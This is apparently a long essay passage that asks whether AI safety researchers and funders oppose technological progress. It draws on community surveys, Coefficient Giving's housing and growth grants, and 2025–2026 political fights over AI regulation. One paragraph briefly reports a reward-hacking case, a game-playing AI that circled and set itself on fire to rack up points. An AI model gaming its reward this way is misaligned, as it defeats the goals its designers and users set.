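These rows are not independent, because some people probably appear in several of them. Nearly half of the people who took the 2022 LessWrong survey had also taken that year's Astral Codex Ten survey, and 28% of respondents to the 2023 LessWrong survey considered themselves effective altruists.

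The surveys show little sign that rationalists have moved to the right, though some members believe they have, citing more links to right-wing writers and more open distrust of government. Conservatives made up 2.8% of LessWrong's survey respondents in 2011 and 2.0% in 2023, when another 1.2% called themselves reactionaries. The share of Astral Codex Ten readers with a favourable opinion of Donald Trump rose from 4.3% to 7.4% between the 2024 and 2025 surveys, a large relative change in a very small group.

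Online posts and comments can also be a poor guide to what the community thinks. Alexander thought from his comment section that his readers wanted the harshest possible punishments for crime. When he asked them in 2025, 86% wanted no jail time for a first shoplifting offence. People who argue about AI on forums may be just as unrepresentative.

### Why the libertarian share varies so much

Depending on the survey, libertarians make up 7% to 34% of the people around AI safety. Much of this variation reflects a real difference between communities, since LessWrong has libertarian roots and effective altruism began with global poverty. Harper's found "apocalyptic libertarians" in Silicon Valley in 2015. That description fits LessWrong better than effective altruism, although libertarians have never been a majority even on LessWrong.

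The answer options also affect the results. In the EA Survey, "libertarian" is one option in a list that otherwise runs from left to right, so someone who favours free markets and also identifies as centre-left must choose between the two. The Astral Codex Ten reader survey has separate questions for position on a scale and for political label. Among respondents who identify as effective altruists, 15.3% chose "libertarian", twice the share in the EA Survey. Some of that gap must also come from who reads the blog, since its author has called himself a "sort-of-libertarian".

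The scale runs from 1 to 10 with no midpoint, so centrists have to pick a side. Of the effective altruists, 16.4% chose the right half, but most of these (9.7% of the total) chose the point closest to the centre. Far fewer said they were on the right in the EA Survey, which lets people answer "centre".

People who call themselves libertarian don't all hold the views the label suggests. In the 2022 LessWrong survey, where a third of respondents were libertarians, the average answer was 2.7 on taxes and 2.8 on the minimum wage, on a scale where 1 meant lower and 5 meant higher. Support for a basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, averaged 3.7 out of 5, and support for open immigration averaged 4.1. On average, then, the community is liberal on social questions, close to the middle on economic ones and in favour of at least one very large government programme. The libertarian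 label alone doesn't show that LessWrong's libertarians would reject every rule about AI on principle.

AE Studio surveyed alignment researchers and effective altruists at the same time with largely the same questions, so the two groups can be compared fairly directly. About 55% of the alignment researchers were progressive, compared with about 80% of the effective altruists. The researchers were closer to LessWrong's readers, which is unsurprising because most of them were recruited there. Their libertarian share may well lie between the EA Survey's 7% and LessWrong's 34%, but this is a guess.

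### Worry about AI, and the wording of the question

Alignment researchers and the American public appear to have similar views on the pace of AI. In 2024, more than 60% of alignment researchers supported pausing or dramatically slowing development, and in the 2026 AP-NORC poll, 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast. The questions differ, since someone can think AI is developing too fast without supporting a pause or dramatic slowdown, and the public may have grown more worried in the two years between the polls. But if most people want AI to slow down, that desire doesn't set safety researchers apart, and treating it as anti-technology would make most Americans anti-technology too, including many who use AI every week.

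People may still worry about AI for different reasons. Somebody recently compared Astral Codex Ten's readers with respondents to the General Social Survey, a long-running study of American adults, and was surprised to find the readers less worried about AI. But the General Social Survey asked whether people worried that AI would take over many jobs, while Scott Alexander asked his readers about existential risk from AI. A reader who expects AI to replace most office workers, and looks forward to it, could be very worried about existential risk and not at all worried about jobs. The comparison was also flawed because it relied on AI-written code and converted a ten-point political scale to a seven-point one by a method that the person who made it admitted was unsound.

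The signatures on the 2023 pause letter and the laboratory employees' statement of July 2026 show that many informed people were willing to publicly support the demands, but nobody knows how many others read the documents and declined to sign. Even a survey with only 125 respondents records the people who disagreed.

If safety researchers are much gloomier about AI than the AI experts in Pew's 2024 survey, technical knowledge alone is unlikely to be the cause. They may have feared AI before they chose the job, or the job may have made them gloomier by exposing them to more arguments about what could go wrong. Interviewing the same people before they enter the field and again a few years later could separate these explanations, which a single survey can't do.

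### The few questions about other technologies

No published survey seems to cover safety researchers' views on housing, nuclear power, economic growth or technology in general. A few questions in the LessWrong surveys come closest, but the respondents were the site's readers.

In 2023, about 400 of these readers rated their agreement with various statements from 1 to 5. "Genetically modified organisms will make farming more effective in the future" averaged 4.6, one of the highest scores in the survey. The statement that people should protect the environment by choosing local, seasonal food over imports averaged only 2.3. Readers also leaned against calling Elon Musk's plan to colonise Mars a useless vanity project, at 2.6, and agreed that teaching will need to incorporate AI, at 3.9. A community opposed to modern technology would have answered most of these differently.

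The wording of the survey statements limits what the answers prove. An opponent of genetically modified crops could agree that they will make farming more effective and still want them banned. The Mars statement measures opinions of Musk as well as views of space travel. The community also prides itself on getting facts right, and some members may have treated the statements as questions of fact rather than questions of attitude.

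Other answers suggest that the founders' transhumanism has survived on the site. In 2023, 4.6% of respondents had signed up for cryonics, the freezing of a person's body or brain after death in the hope that future medicine can revive them. Hardly anyone in the general public has done so. A further 29% of respondents wanted to sign up but hadn't got around to it or couldn't do so where they lived, and another 29% didn't want to. In the 2022 survey, respondents' average belief in the "great stagnation", Tyler Cowen's thesis that innovation and growth have slowed since about 1970, was 2.4 out of 5. Many people in the progress movement accept the thesis and regard it as a reason to act, so LessWrong's readers may be less pessimistic about recent progress than they are.

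The readers had little confidence in government. Their agreement with the statement "The government knows well how to balance costs and benefits" averaged 2.0. This is evidence against the claim that the whole community wants state control. Members who share this distrust but want governments to license AI must believe either that AI is dangerous enough to justify clumsy rules, as Katja Grace argued, or that regulators would handle AI better than they handle other things.

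The people who run these surveys have little room to add questions. *2025 Unofficial LessWrong Census/Survey* (2025) invited readers to take a new round of the survey, open until January 2026. When someone complained that it didn't ask how people use chatbots, the organiser said he had asked about this the year before but cut those questions because an experienced surveyor had advised him to stop at about 70. But he included some of the remaining questions out of his own curiosity, and a few on nuclear power or housing would fit easily if the community wanted to know its members' views on them.

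### What a good survey would ask

A survey comparing safety researchers with the public should draw the researchers from a list, such as everyone who has published a safety paper or worked at a safety organisation in the past three years, and the organisers should report how many refused. About 400 responses would give a margin of error of 5 points. Pollsters such as Pew already ask Americans about some of these technologies, so the survey could copy their wording and use their results for comparison.

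The questions should cover technologies that divide people, such as nuclear power, genetically modified food, gene editing to prevent inherited disease, driverless cars and research on slowing ageing. For each, respondents could say whether governments should make development easier, make it harder or leave the rules as they are. The housing question should be about new flats on the respondent's own street, because many people support building in general but oppose it near their homes. Another question should ask whether rich countries should aim for more economic growth, since degrowth supporters would say no.

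Comparing safety researchers with the whole public could still mislead. Most of AE Studio's respondents were young men, who may like new technology more than average whatever they think about AI. Suppose, hypothetically, that 50% of the public, 70% of young men with science degrees and 72% of safety researchers want more nuclear power. Defenders of the field could truthfully say that safety researchers are far more pro-nuclear than the public, but this would show only that AI safety recruits from science departments. If the researchers' figure were 55%, they would still be more pro-nuclear than the public, but much less so than young men with science degrees, and critics could cite that gap as a real sign of caution.

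Other questions should separate accusations that people conflate. Respondents could say which of several measures they support, from publishing safety tests to banning superintelligence to halting all AI research, and whether they would still support each one if it delayed new medicines by a year, or by ten. A researcher who would abandon a ban over a short delay holds a very different position from one who would accept any delay. Respondents could also estimate the probability of catastrophe. If their forecasts drive their policy views, those who accept the longest delays should also give the highest probabilities.

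The survey should end with this question: if researchers had proven that a superintelligence was safe, should people build it? Neither Andreessen nor Torres has asked anyone this. People who answer "no" should also be asked why. One might dislike the world such a machine would create, another might think its owners would have too much power, and a third might not believe that anyone could prove it safe. Only the first reason would do much to support critics' claim that safety researchers are against progress.

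## Housing, energy and growth: what safety funders and researchers support

Spending is a useful second test of what people in AI safety think about other technologies, because it takes more commitment than agreeing with a survey statement. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025, is one of the field's leading funders. Most of its money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. *2025 Letter from the CEO* (Berger, 2026) reports that Coefficient Giving directed over $1 billion in 2025, including more than $200 million from other donors.

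### A decade of grants for building and research

Open Philanthropy's housing grants began small. In September 2015 it recommended $97,865 for the Urban Institute, a think tank, to work on what holds back housing supply around Washington, D.C. It also paid a local group to organise residents in favour of building. Open Philanthropy's *Smart Growth America Greater Greater Washington Education Project* gives the reason that it had found very few groups doing so. From 2016 Open Philanthropy supported the national YIMBY conferences.

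California YIMBY, which campaigns for state laws that allow more homes, received much more. Open Philanthropy recommended $500,000 in April 2018, although it considered the grant "unusually risky", partly because the organisation was new. It recommended another $350,000 that August, $2 million in 2019, $2.6 million in 2021 and $3 million later. Alexander Berger, now Open Philanthropy's chief executive, investigated the first three grants.

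Coefficient Giving had spent almost $27 million on housing by March 2025, and over $20 million since 2021 on speeding up science and technology, according to its *Announcing Our New $120M Abundance & Growth Fund* (2025). The funder was a founding donor of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that wants to remove obstacles to innovation and has helped the National Science Foundation test new ways to fund high-risk research.

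The new fund promised at least $120 million over three years. Good Ventures committed half, and other donors, including Patrick Collison, who helped start the progress movement, matched it. The fund argues that science and technology have been the main drivers of economic growth, and that regulation, even when well meant, creates scarcity and slows progress. Its staff work on housing, research, energy permits, clinical trials and the government's ability to get things done. Andreessen would agree with most of this reasoning, but he lists existential risk, the funder's other major concern, among his enemies.

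That other concern receives far more money, as the figures in Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) show.

| Coefficient Giving's commitments | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety | $168 million | $351 million | over $1 billion expected |
| Biosecurity | $30 million | $65 million | over $150 million so far |
| Abundance and growth | about $15 million | about $40 million | about $40 million |

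*The bottom row gives approximate yearly rates, not audited totals. The 2024 figure is what Good Ventures was spending before the fund, and the later ones divide $120 million by three.*

In 2026 the funder expects to commit about 25 times as much to AI safety as to abundance and growth, so it clearly considers AI the more urgent problem. But $40 million a year is still a lot to spend on getting people homes, power and medicines sooner, and a funder that disliked technology in general would have no reason to spend it.

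### What an extra home is worth

Most American cities limit how much floor space a builder may put on a plot. When well-paid jobs attract people to such a city, builders can't add enough homes, and newcomers bid up the price of existing ones. Coefficient Giving's *Land Use Reform* relies on a method that the economists Edward Glaeser, Joseph Gyourko and Raven Saks used to measure how much such rules raise prices. They compared the price of a home with the combined cost of construction and land. The two should be roughly equal where builders compete freely, so a large gap suggests that rules are restricting construction. They estimated the increase at 12% in New York, 19% in Boston, 22% in Washington, 34% in Los Angeles and 53% in San Francisco, and close to zero in most other places.

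Coefficient Giving calculated that renters in those five areas were paying about $30 billion extra a year. Most of that is a transfer to landlords, not a loss to the country. The loss comes from homes that people would have paid for but nobody was allowed to build, and a rough calculation put it at around $100 billion. A model by two other economists, Chang-Tai Hsieh and Enrico Moretti, gave a much larger loss of over $2 trillion a year in output, because the rules keep workers out of the most productive cities. The funder treated this as an upper bound, since most of the American workforce would have to move to a few cities to realise the gain.

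To decide whether a campaign is worth funding, it also needs the value of one extra home. Open Philanthropy's *California YIMBY*, which explains the 2019 grant, puts this in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars for coastal California. About a third of the benefit comes from lower rents, and the rest from higher wages for people who can move to the area or avoid leaving it. The estimate assumes that:

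- people's demand for housing has a price elasticity of −0.58, so rents must fall by about 1.7% before people will occupy 1% more homes;
- landlords have two to three times the income of renters, and a dollar is worth correspondingly less to them;
- workers who move to a high-wage area really do earn more because of the move;
- the benefits last ten years.

Open Philanthropy doesn't publish its arithmetic, but invented round numbers show how the rent portion works. In a city of one million homes, half of them rented at $1,500 a month, one more home would increase the stock by 0.0001% and lower each rent by about three cents a year. The half a million renters would together save about $15,500 a year, or $155,000 over ten years. Their landlords would lose the same amount, but each dollar they lose counts for a third to a half as much, so the net gain is equivalent to giving renters $78,000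 to $103,000. If that is a third of the total benefit, the home is worth about $230,000 to $310,000, in line with the published figure.

The assumption about wages matters most, because it accounts for two-thirds of the value. If people who move to San Francisco earn more mainly because they were already more skilled, much of that value disappears. Open Philanthropy called the assumption strong but said recent research seemed to support it.

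At $200,000 a home, the $2 million grant would repay its cost if it led to ten homes. Coefficient Giving requires far more, because it could give the money to much poorer people instead. It counts a 1% rise in income as equally valuable to everyone, so a dollar is worth 100 times as much to someone on $500 a year as to someone on $50,000. Soon after the fund's launch, Alexander Berger said that a grant must do about 2,100 times as much good per dollar as giving cash to the person on $50,000, or about 21 times as much as giving it to the person on $500. He valued an extra home in a tightly restricted American city at just over $400,000, so the funder needs one additional home for roughly every $200 it spends on advocacy.

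By that standard, the almost $27 million spent on housing up to March 2025 would have to produce about 135,000 homes that would not otherwise exist. One grantee, Open New York, helped to pass "City of Yes", a zoning reform that the city's planners expect to add 80,000 homes over 15 years. If the grants got full credit for those homes, they would be more than halfway to that total. But many other people worked for the reform, and the 80,000 homes are a forecast, so the claimed return is plausible but unproven. Berger's newer valuation also comes from an internal report, so outsiders can check only the older one.

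The case for the research grants is harder to make. The fund's announcement quotes an estimate by the economists Ben Jones and Larry Summers that each dollar of research and development returns $14.40 to society. Berger put ordinary scientific research at about 70 on the scale that runs to 2,100, so just funding more of it would fail the test. The fund instead backs reforms that might make everybody's research more productive. To pass, a dollar spent on these reforms has to do 30 times as much good as a dollar spent on research itself. When a questioner doubted this, Berger agreed that scepticism was reasonable.

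The figure for science rests on work by Matt Clancy, the economist who leads the fund. His estimates ranged from 50 to 330, depending partly on how likely research is to help cause a disaster. Clancy included that risk, which an accelerationist would probably leave out, and still concluded that science is worth much more than it costs.

### What the grants can prove

A funder's grants are good evidence about the people who choose them, and at Coefficient Giving few people make those choices. On the AI and biosecurity side, a typical grant needs approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. The growth team is separate, and according to Coefficient Giving's blog, its members came from housing policy, energy, medical statistics and journalism. None of them was hired to work on risks from superintelligence.

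The teams also seem to picture the future differently. The head of the AI work thinks transformative AI may arrive within the next few years. In April 2026, Coefficient Giving's growth team released *What Is Progress Worth?*, a calculator that projects ordinary economic growth for 300 years with and without a given policy. Its simplified projections need not be taken literally, but someone convinced that AI will soon transform or end the economy would be unlikely to choose that method.

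Berger has warned against seeing Coefficient Giving as a single funder whose leaders divide one pot of money, because its donors have their own preferences. So the grants can't show that safety researchers favor growth, since a researcher funded to study language models may have no opinion about housing policy.

A few very influential people support both AI safety and pro-growth causes such as housing. Moskovitz and Tuna fund both. Berger spent years on YIMBY grants and now runs an organisation that commits hundreds of millions of dollars a year to AI safety. The organisation recently hired Caleb Watney, a co-founder of the Institute for Progress, to lead its AI policy work in Washington. These decisions are evidence against the claim that AI safety's funders are hostile to progress.

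When the fund opened, several effective altruists suggested that the abundance grants were meant to gain influence. One thought that supporting popular reforms would win goodwill and contacts with other donors, and might help sympathetic people into office. Another guessed that the aim was to give Democrats an attractive alternative to Donald Trump. They found it odd that a funder devoted to cost-effectiveness had chosen to promote growth in one of the world's richest countries, and had not published a comparison between this work and its other causes.

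Berger answered that the housing and innovation grants met the funder's usual standard, and that it had found more opportunities of that quality than its old budget could cover. He added that better research in rich countries benefits everyone, though decades later. The timing of the first housing grants also supports his account. They began in 2015, when there was little AI legislation to influence and YIMBYs had few powerful allies. The 2025 expansion is easier to read as political, since the announcement cites an opening in national politics. Both motives could be real. But a donor who wanted only influence could have funded many other popular causes, and one who disliked new technology would presumably have chosen something else.

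### Named people and their views

Some people who are prominent in arguments about AI or connected with the grants have also written about their views on other subjects. The examples here are not a representative sample.

Yudkowsky is the clearest case, because he wants the most drastic limits on AI but objects to slow drug approval, NIMBY laws and the campaign against nuclear power. Tom Davidson, who also studies how quickly AI might transform the world, calculated while at Open Philanthropy that the returns to research are even higher than Jones and Summers found, once the benefits to other countries are included. Katja Grace has argued for considering a slowdown in AI, but she also wants better medicine.

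Effective altruists have also argued for building more housing. The *Land use reform* entry in their online topic guide suggests contacting local candidates who favour dense housing or volunteering for an advocacy group. Its reading list includes *Make more land*, which the effective altruist Jeff Kaufman posted on LessWrong in 2019.

Others are less keen on progress in general. One effective altruist responded to the fund by saying it was quite unclear that speeding up science does more good than harm at present, and asked for differential technological development instead. This doubt is broader than opposition to superintelligence, because the fund's research grants mostly aim to improve institutions for all of science. Differential development still means speeding up some technologies, so this isn't a wish for less technology. Jeffrey Heninger's doubts are about AGI, not progress. The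 LessWrong commenter who was happy to reclaim the word "Luddite" comes closer to what critics have in mind.

None of these statements concerns self-driving cars. On genetically modified crops, the best evidence is still the survey of LessWrong's readers.

A longer list of quotations wouldn't settle how common such views are. Suppose that 1,000 people work in AI safety and 20 of them have praised nuclear power in print. If the other 980 have written nothing about it, the share in favour could be anywhere from 2% to 100%. People who write about nuclear power also tend to feel strongly about it, and a researcher who disliked it might keep quiet among enthusiastic colleagues. Defenders and critics of the field will also choose the quotations that support their side. A list can only refute a universal claim, such as that everyone who wants AI stopped also wants to stop everything else.

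### The abundance movement and AI in 2026

The movement that Coefficient Giving helped to finance has begun to win. Breakthrough Journal (2026) counts the ROAD to Housing Act among the few major bipartisan laws of the current Congress, and reports that state legislatures have passed hundreds of bills on housing and energy permits in two years. A federal bill to ease energy permits was close to passing. This is a supporter's account, since the writer helps to produce the movement's annual conference. But people further left have moved in the same direction. The Economic Security Project, which proposes public housing options as well as land use reform, quotes Politico magazine as saying that "the left's housing civil war is ending", and says that progressives increasingly want both more homes and protection from abusive landlords.

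The abundance movement is small for its reputation. A hostile investigation by The American Prospect estimated its philanthropic income at tens of millions of dollars a year, compared with about $9 billion for the climate movement. Coefficient Giving's fund could therefore supply a large part of that income. Critics such as the Revolving Door Project accuse the movement of serving its "billionaire benefactors". Breakthrough Journal replies that billionaires fund most such coalitions, including the critics' own, though it admits that abundance often suits the interests of capital. The reply shows that the critics are inconsistent, but donors may still have influence.

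Unlike housing, AI divides the movement's supporters. Some treat it as one more thing to build. Breakthrough Journal says that building "the Machine God", a half-joking name for superhuman AI, needs more public support, as do ending the housing crisis and quadrupling the energy supply. Data centres need land, permits and power lines, which the movement already wants to make easier to get. The journal warns that the public is turning against data centres, along with solar farms, new homes and aluminium smelters.

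Other supporters of the movement see AI as a danger. Coefficient Giving's AI team says the world isn't ready for transformative AI, while its growth team funds permit reforms that would also help AI companies expand. One effective altruist, discussing the funder's sponsorship of the movement's 2025 conference, feared that conservative think tanks such as the Foundation for American Innovation were speeding up the AI race. No one has published a count of how many supporters take each side, and many who joined to lower rents may have no settled opinion on AI.

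Money may make the division harder to avoid. Breakthrough Journal cites an estimate that share sales by Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX could make as much as $100 billion available for philanthropy, much of it from people inclined to support abundance. Coefficient Giving is preparing its AI safety grantees for a similar increase in donations. Campaigners for new homes and researchers who fear superintelligence may soon depend on the same fortunes, which will be larger if AI companies grow quickly. A supporter who wants both cheap electricity and strict limits on the largest AI models will also have to decide whether to support a data centre's application for a new power line.

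## 2025 and 2026: super PACs, populist allies and the charge of seeking control

In February 2025 JD Vance, the new US vice-president, told a summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. He said "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future, but building power plants and chip factories would (Washington Times, 2025).

One of Vance's four main points was that excessive regulation could kill a young industry, according to Roll Call's transcript, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025). He complained that European privacy law burdens small firms with endless legal costs, and said that restricting AI would "unfairly benefit incumbents". This last objection is about who gains from the rules, like Andreessen's bootlegger argument of 2023, and it became much more prominent over the next two years.

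In August 2025, David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advised the White House on AI, wrote on X that the "doomer narratives" had been wrong, because the leading models were similar in capability and none was improving itself fast enough to pull ahead. That was a reasonable test of the forecasts. In October he questioned Anthropic's motives. Pietsch (2025), in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, quotes his claim that the company had "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy". Regulatory capture means that an industry gets its regulators to serve its own interests. Sacks also blamed Anthropic for a "frenzy" of state laws that he said was hurting start-ups.

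He was responding to Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and former technology journalist. In *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, Clark (2025) compared humanity to a child who sees shapes in a dark bedroom, turns on the light and finds real creatures instead of a pile of clothes. He called himself a "true technology optimist" who was also "deeply afraid". The first phrase is weaker evidence of enthusiasm than it sounds, because Clark applies it to anyone who thinks AGI is possible and may arrive soon, which includes Yudkowsky. But Clark also says he is optimistic about getting AI to work for people, which Yudkowsky is not.

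One passage of the essay supports Sacks's charge. Clark writes that a public crisis gives policymakers "air cover for more ambitious things", and he wants to tell many more people what worries him. A critic could reasonably call this a plan to use fear. However, Clark wants the public to use its pressure to make AI companies, including his own, disclose data on jobs, children's safety and misaligned systems. He also recalls a blog post that he and Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, published in December 2016, when both worked at OpenAI. It described an AI that was supposed to win a boat race in a video game but instead drove in circles, repeatedly setting itself on fire, because it scored more points that way. Anthropic was founded in 2021, so its commercial interests can't have caused the worry, although they may affect what its founders do about it.

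Clark called the attack "perplexing", according to The Decoder, and said Anthropic was "extremely lined up" with the administration in many areas. His reply answered the suggestion that the company was a political enemy but not the charge of regulatory capture, since a company can agree with a government on most things and still want rules that hurt its rivals.

In four lectures in San Francisco that September and October, Peter Thiel argued that the Antichrist of Christian prophecy would today win power by promising to save people from disasters such as nuclear war and dangerous AI. He described this figure as a Luddite who wants to stop all science, and named Yudkowsky and the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg as examples of the type. Thiel has a point about power, because a worldwide halt to large training runs would need an intrusive international authority. But he is wrong that Yudkowsky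 wants to stop all science. Yudkowsky wants faster drug approval, as well as research on raising human intelligence so that smarter people can work on alignment.

### Leading the Future and its rival

Meanwhile, investors and executives had begun to spend heavily on elections. A super PAC is an American political committee that can raise and spend unlimited money if it does not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, which launched in August 2025, copied the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, according to HR NEWS's *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026). Their strategy is to raise a very large fund, help friendly candidates in both parties and make an example of a few hostile ones.

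Popular Information's *The AI industry’s $100 million play to influence the 2026 elections* attributes $50 million to the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz together and another $50 million to Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. These totals seem to include pledges. HR NEWS, citing an analysis by The Intercept, reports that each investor gave $12.5 million in 2025 and that Brockman and his wife gave $25 million.

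Leading the Future (2025) asked for a "clear, and consistent national regulatory framework", so it does not campaign against all regulation, but in practice that framework would replace the stricter laws that some states were passing. The group also did not speak for the White House. Popular Information reports that someone familiar with Trump's thinking called it "a slap in the face" because it had hired a Democratic operative and planned to help some Democrats.

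Its first two advertisements appeared in December 2025. Gold (2025) notes in *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* that one, which supported a Republican in Texas, did not mention AI directly. The other attacked Alex Bores, a New York legislator running for Congress. Bores had sponsored the RAISE Act, which requires AI companies to publish safety protocols and report serious incidents to the state. The advertisement said that his approach would "crush innovation" and that groups funded by Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted cryptocurrency fraudster, were backing him. Popular Information calls the second claim inaccurate. The link between the two men was effective altruism. Bores had received donations from people connected with the movement, and Bankman-Fried had given money to effective altruist groups before his arrest.

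The first claim is also hard to reconcile with Popular Information's description of the bill. The bill covers companies with more than $100 million in revenue, so it would exempt nearly all the start-ups that Sacks said he wanted to protect.

Supporters of regulation soon had a large fund too. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman, and Chris Stewart, a former Republican one, founded a network called Public First. According to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*, its Public First Action arm had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, and Leading the Future had $125 million. Anthropic's donation made the charge of regulatory capture more plausible, because a company was now paying to elect the people who would write its rules. The donation would also make sense if Anthropic's leaders believe what they say about the risks.

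### Allies with other reasons to say no

Safety advocates also gained allies who had never worried about superintelligence. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Child-safety groups, the Teamsters union and many state officials had opposed the moratorium alongside the safety groups. They could work together without agreeing about extinction because they all wanted states to keep the power to legislate.

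The allies find it harder to agree when they have to propose policies. In September 2026 Steve Bannon and Bernie Sanders, the socialist senator from Vermont, both spoke at the Pro-Human Assembly, a conference in Washington. As Texas Public Radio reports, Sanders wanted an immediate pause, a permanent ban on superintelligence and a treaty with China. Bannon wanted slower development and a national regulator, but he also wanted to cut China off from American AI completely, which is close to the opposite of a treaty.

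Bannon's side of the coalition includes national conservatives, who put nation, religion and family ahead of free markets. Safety advocates have argued online about whether to work with them. One supporter listed the national conservatives' concerns, including mass unemployment, chatbots that addict children, censorship of conservative opinions and transhumanism, which they consider an insult to God. An opponent replied that hardly any of these concerns are about whether people can control advanced AI, and that nationalists who want to leave the United Nations won't support international limits on computing power. A third person said it would be enough if the conservatives wanted to stop building AGI, for whatever reason. That might be enough to pass a national ban, but it would not produce a treaty, and many safety researchers think a ban in one country would just let another take the lead.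 The alliance is also odd because national conservatives object to transhumanism, while the founders of AI safety hoped to become posthuman.

Opponents of data centres are probably the most numerous of the new allies. HR NEWS attributes their anger more to electricity bills than to abstract fears about AI. Some would presumably welcome the same AI models if the data centres were in another county.

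Jeff Kaufman, the effective altruist who wrote *Make more land*, has said that such allies make him uncomfortable. He fears that AI will let ordinary people create pandemics, help governments watch and control their citizens, and end up running critical systems without adequate safeguards. He quit his job to work on one of these dangers, and he wants AI to slow down. But he is inclined to favour building things, and he thinks many popular complaints about AI are weak. He says critics greatly exaggerate its use of energy and water, and that more solar power and desalination could supply both. He thinks people unfairly compare AI's typical work with the best human work. He also expects more people to make art as it becomes easier, just as earlier technology led to more artists than ever.

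He takes other everyday complaints seriously. Scammers used to need accomplices, who cost money and might refuse to take part, but AI removes both obstacles. Pupils can cheat more easily than ever. He expects AI to increase employment at first, as railways initially created more work for horses, and then to make human workers as marginal as horses became.

If AI policy is only a choice between going faster and going slower, Kaufman wants the same thing as the people who make the weak complaints, and political movements usually succeed by accepting members with very different values. But he thinks the habit of stressing the harms of anything new has done great damage by blocking homes, nuclear power and genetically modified crops, and he doesn't want to encourage it. For now he still objects to arguments he thinks are wrong, while trying to put more emphasis on where he agrees with the people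 who make them. One reader advised him not to spend much effort correcting people who already roughly agreed with him about what to do.

That advice works only if the same policy serves both groups' aims. A campaign that wins because voters dislike power lines will produce laws about power lines, and those laws could stop a solar farm while a company trains its next model elsewhere. Barnett's 2022 warning about clumsy copyright law also applies here. A safety advocate can avoid much of the problem by working with data-centre opponents on a law that requires safety tests and staying out of local substation disputes.

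Richard Ngo, a researcher who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, worried about what a popular movement might do to the field. He imagined one future in which safety researchers know more about the newest AI systems than anyone else, and talented young researchers seek them out. He also imagined one in which AI safety resembles environmentalism. AI researchers who attend its meetings are told they are "worse than Hitler", and the movement reaches more people but alienates the most competent ones.

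A former organiser of the Fridays for Future climate protests answered that activists and climate scientists had stood together, and cited a survey in which activists said they took their goals from the science. He also credited climate campaigns with helping to fund solar research, though he called opposition to nuclear power "exactly as dumb" as Ngo had implied. Ngo said he had been thinking of someone like an oil executive who asks how to cut his company's emissions and gets a cold reception. He was less sure that the gains in renewable energy outweighed the losses in nuclear power.

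The organiser was right about scientists, but Ngo's oil executive is the better comparison for AI. Climate scientists mostly work at universities, so a campaign against oil companies doesn't harm them. But many of the people who understand the newest AI models work for the companies that make them. A movement that treats all those employees as villains will lose advice it needs, and perhaps some whistleblowers.

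A Transformer article argues for taking that risk. Safety advocates spent years talking privately to executives and officials, but this did not produce the regulation they wanted. Every demographic group in a 2025 poll ranked existential risk last among its worries about AI, so the article suggests that the issue will reach the agenda only alongside concerns about jobs, surveillance and children. Alex McCoy, who works on left-wing alliances for the advocacy group Humans First, expects Congress to legislate in any case and to listen to whoever has organised. Yudkowsky met Sanders in February 2026, after his circle had treated public persuasion as a distraction for decades.

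The commentator Anton Leicht objects that a movement that campaigns on every AI issue will drop existential risk first, since data-centre moratoriums attract more supporters. He thinks safety advocates' main assets are their credibility as experts and the public's vague support for regulation, and that a badly run popular movement could waste both.

Violence was another fear. On 10 April 2026, somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home in San Francisco. Police arrested a 20-year-old who had reportedly posted 34 messages on the public chat server of PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a pause in AI development. PauseAI said that it "unequivocally condemns this attack". Transformer notes that people in AI safety quickly condemned it too, while many other people on social media cheered.

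Some of the people in these alliances who want AI slowed oppose building in general, and it would be fair to call them hostile to technology. The founders' writings, the funders' grants and the surveys are evidence about other people, so they can't be used to test the older accusation against these allies.

### The letter, the resignation and the essay

Calls to slow AI down then came from inside the companies. In July 2026, more than 1,000 laboratory employees signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter requesting the means to slow AI down rather than an actual slowdown. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI before Anthropic, accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Johnston reports that Coxon's posts had 173 million views within about two weeks. Four days after Coxon resigned from Anthropic, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that outside evaluators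 work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate the speed of its progress, and that governments eventually cooperate worldwide. Altman and Elon Musk endorsed the idea of pacing.

None of these people fits the old insult well. Amodei runs one of the companies that have pushed AI forward fastest, and Coxon had chosen to work at two of them. Opponents still mocked them as doomers. Trump wrote that fears of AI taking over the world were "a HOAX", and Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most of the industry's chips, called the warnings "made up". A post from a Defense Department account called for "Americanism, not effective altruism". But much of the criticism was now about power. Vance asked why the largest companies were begging for regulation and suggested it might be a "Trojan horse".

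The Dossier, which reported Vance's remark approvingly, made the charge most fully. The newsletter belongs to Jordan Schachtel, a conservative journalist who opposes the safety movement. One article claims that Amodei is "clearly gunning for the creation of an AI cartel" and wants a United Nations for AI. Another divides doomers into effective altruists who would rather halt AI and companies that would rather manage it. It says the two groups agree that "they should be the ones in charge", but concedes that most doomers are sincere.

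Tyler Johnston, who wrote the best-known account of the backlash, is a partisan on the other side. He runs the Midas Project, a watchdog group that has campaigned against OpenAI's conduct. He collected over 10,000 tweets through keyword searches, identified dozens of accounts attacking the safety movement, and sorted their posts into nine lines of attack. All nine became much more common after Coxon resigned. Many of the busiest accounts had ties to the White House, to Andreessen's firm or to political groups such as Leading the Future.

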